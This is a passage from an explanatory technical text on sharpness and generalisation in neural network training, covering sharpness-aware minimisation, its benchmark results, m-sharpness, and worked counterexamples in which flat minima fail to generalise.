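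Without weight decay, both the spherical sharpness and the test accuracy stopped changing once the loss was small, and accuracy ended at 66.4%. Without normalisation, accuracy was 56.8%. Combining weight decay and normalisation clearly mattered on this task. It is less clear that lower spherical sharpness caused the 15-point improvement, since about 12 of those points came after training became unstable, and removing either weight decay or normalisation changes more than the sharpness.

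Lyu and colleagues proved that, for linear regression with batch normalisation, the flattening leads to the exact fit with the smallest slopes, however small the step size, whereas gradient flow can end at any exact fit. In this model the flattest solution is also the smallest-norm solution, unlike in the squared-weight network above.

### Minimising sharpness directly

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, made flatness an explicit goal. SAM tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

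1. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at w, and move uphill a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, return to w, and take an ordinary step of size η with the new gradient.

In the one-parameter bowl ½Sw², SAM's second gradient is S times the uphill point's displacement from the minimum. Suppose S is 100, η is 0.01 and ρ is 0.05. Starting from w = 0.05, SAM evaluates the gradient uphill at 0.1, where it is 10, and moves by 0.1 to w = −0.05. The next update returns it to 0.05. Plain gradient descent would reach the minimum in one step, because S is half its stability limit of 2/η = 200. SAM therefore keeps oscillating where plain gradient descent would settle, and oscillation tends to move the parameters towards flatter parts of a valley.

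The uphill move also lowers the stability limit. On the same bowl, a simpler version of SAM that moves uphill by ρg instead of by a fixed distance becomes unstable when S(1 + ρS) exceeds 2/η. With η and ρ both 0.01, the limit on S is 100, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. In *SAM operates far from home*, Agarwala and Dauphin (2023) found this kind of modified edge of stability in neural networks. Full-batch SAM kept the largest eigenvalues below the level that plain gradient descent reaches.

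Foret and colleagues tested SAM mainly on image classifiers. Each SAM update needs two gradients, so in the CIFAR comparisons they allowed ordinary training twice as many epochs and reported its best result. The table gives test errors, which for ImageNet are the best over several training lengths.

| Task and network | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.2% | 1.6% |
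| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned EfficientNet-L2 | 11.8% | 11.4% |

SAM's extra computation doesn't explain the gains. ResNet-152 had a lower error after 100 epochs of SAM (19.2%) than after 200 or 400 epochs of ordinary training. The improvement was small for EfficientNet-L2, which had already been trained on a much larger set of images.

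SAM helped most when some of the training labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomly changed and the test labels left intact, a ResNet-32 classified 68.8% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 93.4% after SAM. SAM also reduced sharpness. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 after ordinary training and 1 after SAM.

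For larger language models, the results of Watts and colleagues described earlier are about tolerance to rounding. A model that tolerates rounding better does not necessarily predict new text better.

### Why it matters how many examples share a perturbation

SAM's benefit depends on how many examples share one uphill move, a number that Foret and colleagues call m. In the basic method, m is the batch size. When training runs on several processors, each one usually computes its own uphill move, so m is the number of examples per processor. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a smaller m tended to give a lower test error.

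Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared several kinds of weight perturbation in ResNets trained with batches of 128. Random perturbations and uphill moves based on the loss over the whole training set barely helped. Only uphill moves based on the loss over 128 examples lowered the test error substantially.

Foret and colleagues originally justified SAM with a PAC-Bayes bound on the loss under random perturbations. They then replaced the random perturbation with the worst one, which loosens the bound. The method that works best gives each group of examples its own worst perturbation, which loosens the bound further and so weakens the justification.

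Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ruled out two simpler explanations for the benefit of a small m. A single uphill step finds the worst nearby point more accurately for small groups, but taking ten steps did not noticeably improve test error. Small groups change the statistics that batch normalisation uses, but the benefit remained with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch.

Part of the answer may be that m determines which curvature SAM reduces. In the earlier example of 1,000 examples with perpendicular output gradients, the full Hessian has a sharpness of 0.1 and a trace of 100. A perturbation of length ρ shared by all the examples can raise the average loss by at most ½ρ² × 0.1. If each example gets its own perturbation of that length, the limit is ½ρ² × 100, and if each group of m examples shares one, it is ½ρ² × 100/m.

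Sharing one perturbation across the whole dataset thus penalises the largest eigenvalue, while using a separate perturbation for each example penalises the trace. Wen and colleagues cite proofs that SAM with a batch size of one favours exact fits with a small trace, if the steps and perturbations are small enough. The difference between the two penalties could also explain why large-batch SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue in Kaur and colleagues' experiments without improving accuracy.

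Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, give a more general account, which also applies before the network fits its data. Take the simpler version of SAM again, and let a group of m examples have gradient gₘ and Hessian Hₘ. After moving uphill by ρgₘ, the gradient is about gₘ + ρHₘgₘ, which is the gradient of the group's loss plus (ρ/2)‖gₘ‖². Averaged over random groups, the penalty is

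(ρ/2) × (‖∇L‖² + V/m)

where V is the variance of the examples' gradients, as in the minibatch penalty. If the uphill move uses the whole training set, the V term disappears, because differences between the examples cancel before SAM chooses its direction.

In the earlier example, the gradients are 3 and −3, and V is 9. A perturbation based on all the data then gives no penalty, while the penalty is 0.5ρ with m = 9 and 4.5ρ with m = 1. The standard version of SAM, which always moves a distance ρ, has no such simple formula, but Luo and colleagues proved that if the gradients follow a common type of distribution, its penalty also grows as m falls.

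One experiment started from weights that fitted the training data but did badly on test images. With a smaller m, SAM reduced the variation between gradients more and left this bad minimum sooner.

Sharpness defined over small groups of examples doesn't reliably rank networks by test error either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion averaged the worst-case rise in loss over groups of 128 examples. By this measure, networks trained by SAM with batches of 1,024 were flatter than networks trained by ordinary SGD with batches of 128. But their test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. *VASSO* (2025) adds that the definition doesn't specify how to divide the data into groups. Opposite gradients from two examples can cancel only if the examples are in the same group, so the measured sharpness depends on how the data are divided.

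### When the flattest solution memorises

In experiments on real images, changing the sharpness always changes something else. Researchers can avoid this problem by working out mathematically which solutions are flattest and checking whether they generalise. Wen and colleagues did this for four two-layer ReLU networks, measuring sharpness by the Hessian trace. They used the task from Harwani's example, in which each input is a string of +1s and −1s and the right answer is the product of its first two entries. They then trained each network on 100 strings of length 30, using SAM with a batch size of one.

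| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases | no | no |
| Biases and simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

In the first two rows, the only difference is whether the hidden units have biases. To see why this matters, consider a network with biases that fits the data exactly. Its Hessian trace is proportional to the average squared gradient of its output. For strings of length d, a hidden unit with activation h and outgoing weight b contributes

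b²(d + 1) + h² ≥ 2|bh|√(d + 1)

to the squared gradient on each example where it is active. The products bh have to add up to the label, which is 1 or −1. The squared gradient on any example is therefore at least 2√(d + 1), or about 11.1 for d = 30.

A network reaches this minimum if its active units never have opposing effects and each unit has the right balance between incoming and outgoing weights. Harwani compared networks that are right on every string with networks that memorise the training strings, and both kinds can reach it. With 100 training strings out of about a billion possible, the memorising network fails on practically all new inputs.

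When the data lie on a sphere, for example, a unit without a bias can't single out one training example as easily. Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest solutions generalise when the network has no biases, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as d/n up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. Their theorem for batch normalisation requires a specially structured training set, but SAM also succeeded on training sets without that structure.

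In the network with biases, minimising sharpness hurt test performance. SAM reached a much lower trace than full-batch gradient descent with weight decay but performed far worse on new strings, and its test performance began to decline further after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, good and bad solutions also share the lowest trace, but SAM found one that generalises almost perfectly.

These results rule out a general theorem that the flattest exact fits of two-layer ReLU networks generalise. They also show that SAM can generalise in a network where flatness isn't enough. But flatness was enough in two of the four networks, so it may still help with suitable architectures and data. The results don't settle whether deep networks have similar memorising solutions that ordinary training would reach.

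### A sharp minimum that beats a flat one

Schliserman and colleagues show that flatness can fail as a guide to test performance even when the loss is smooth and convex, and so much simpler than a neural network's. A convex loss has no bad local minima, and ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size has strong guarantees on new data in this setting.

Their main example can be worked out by hand. Let n be the number of training examples. Each example z is a random string of 2ⁿ zeros and ones. The model has one weight wᵢ for each position and one extra weight v, and its loss on an example is

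½ max(R − ρ, 0)², where R = √(Σzᵢwᵢ² + v²)

Here ρ sets the radius of the flat region. A weight wᵢ affects the training loss only if at least one training string has a 1 in position i. Each of the 2ⁿ positions has a 1/2ⁿ chance of being 0 in all n strings, so the probability that at least one weight has no effect on the training loss is about 63% or more.

If the weight at that position is 1 and all the others are 0, the training loss is zero at those weights and everywhere within a distance ρ of them. But half of all new strings have a 1 in that position, and the loss on those is ½(1 − ρ)². With ρ = 0.1, the average loss on new data is about 0.20.

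Alternatively, v can be set to ρ and every other weight to 0. Then R equals ρ on every string, so the loss is zero on both the training data and new data. Yet this minimum is sharp, because raising v by δ raises the loss by ½δ². Setting all the weights to zero would be both flat and correct, so the example doesn't show that flat minima are generally bad.

Schliserman and colleagues built problems in which gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss within a radius r of the current parameters converges to a flat minimum but still does badly on new data. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which only approximates that worst case, can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists. In another problem, SAM minimises the training loss but does badly on new data.

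SAM can perform poorly on new data when its perturbation radius r is too large. When SAM takes one step for each of n training examples, with a suitable step size, the upper bound on its loss on new data exceeds that of ordinary gradient descent by a term proportional to r²n. This term adds little to the bound if r is at most about 1/n. The lower bounds describe the worst case, in which the step sizes, the data and sometimes the choice between equally bad perturbations are all picked to make SAM fail.

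They also require an enormous number of weights. With 100 training examples, the first construction needs more than 10³⁰, which is why it doesn't contradict the PAC-Bayes bound. Random noise of standard deviation σ in each of p weights has a length of about σ√p, so noise that stays within a flat region of radius ρ can have a standard deviation of only about ρ/√p per weight. With a prior centred at zero, the KL divergence for the bad minimum is then about p/(2ρ²), which is far larger than n, so the bound guarantees nothing.
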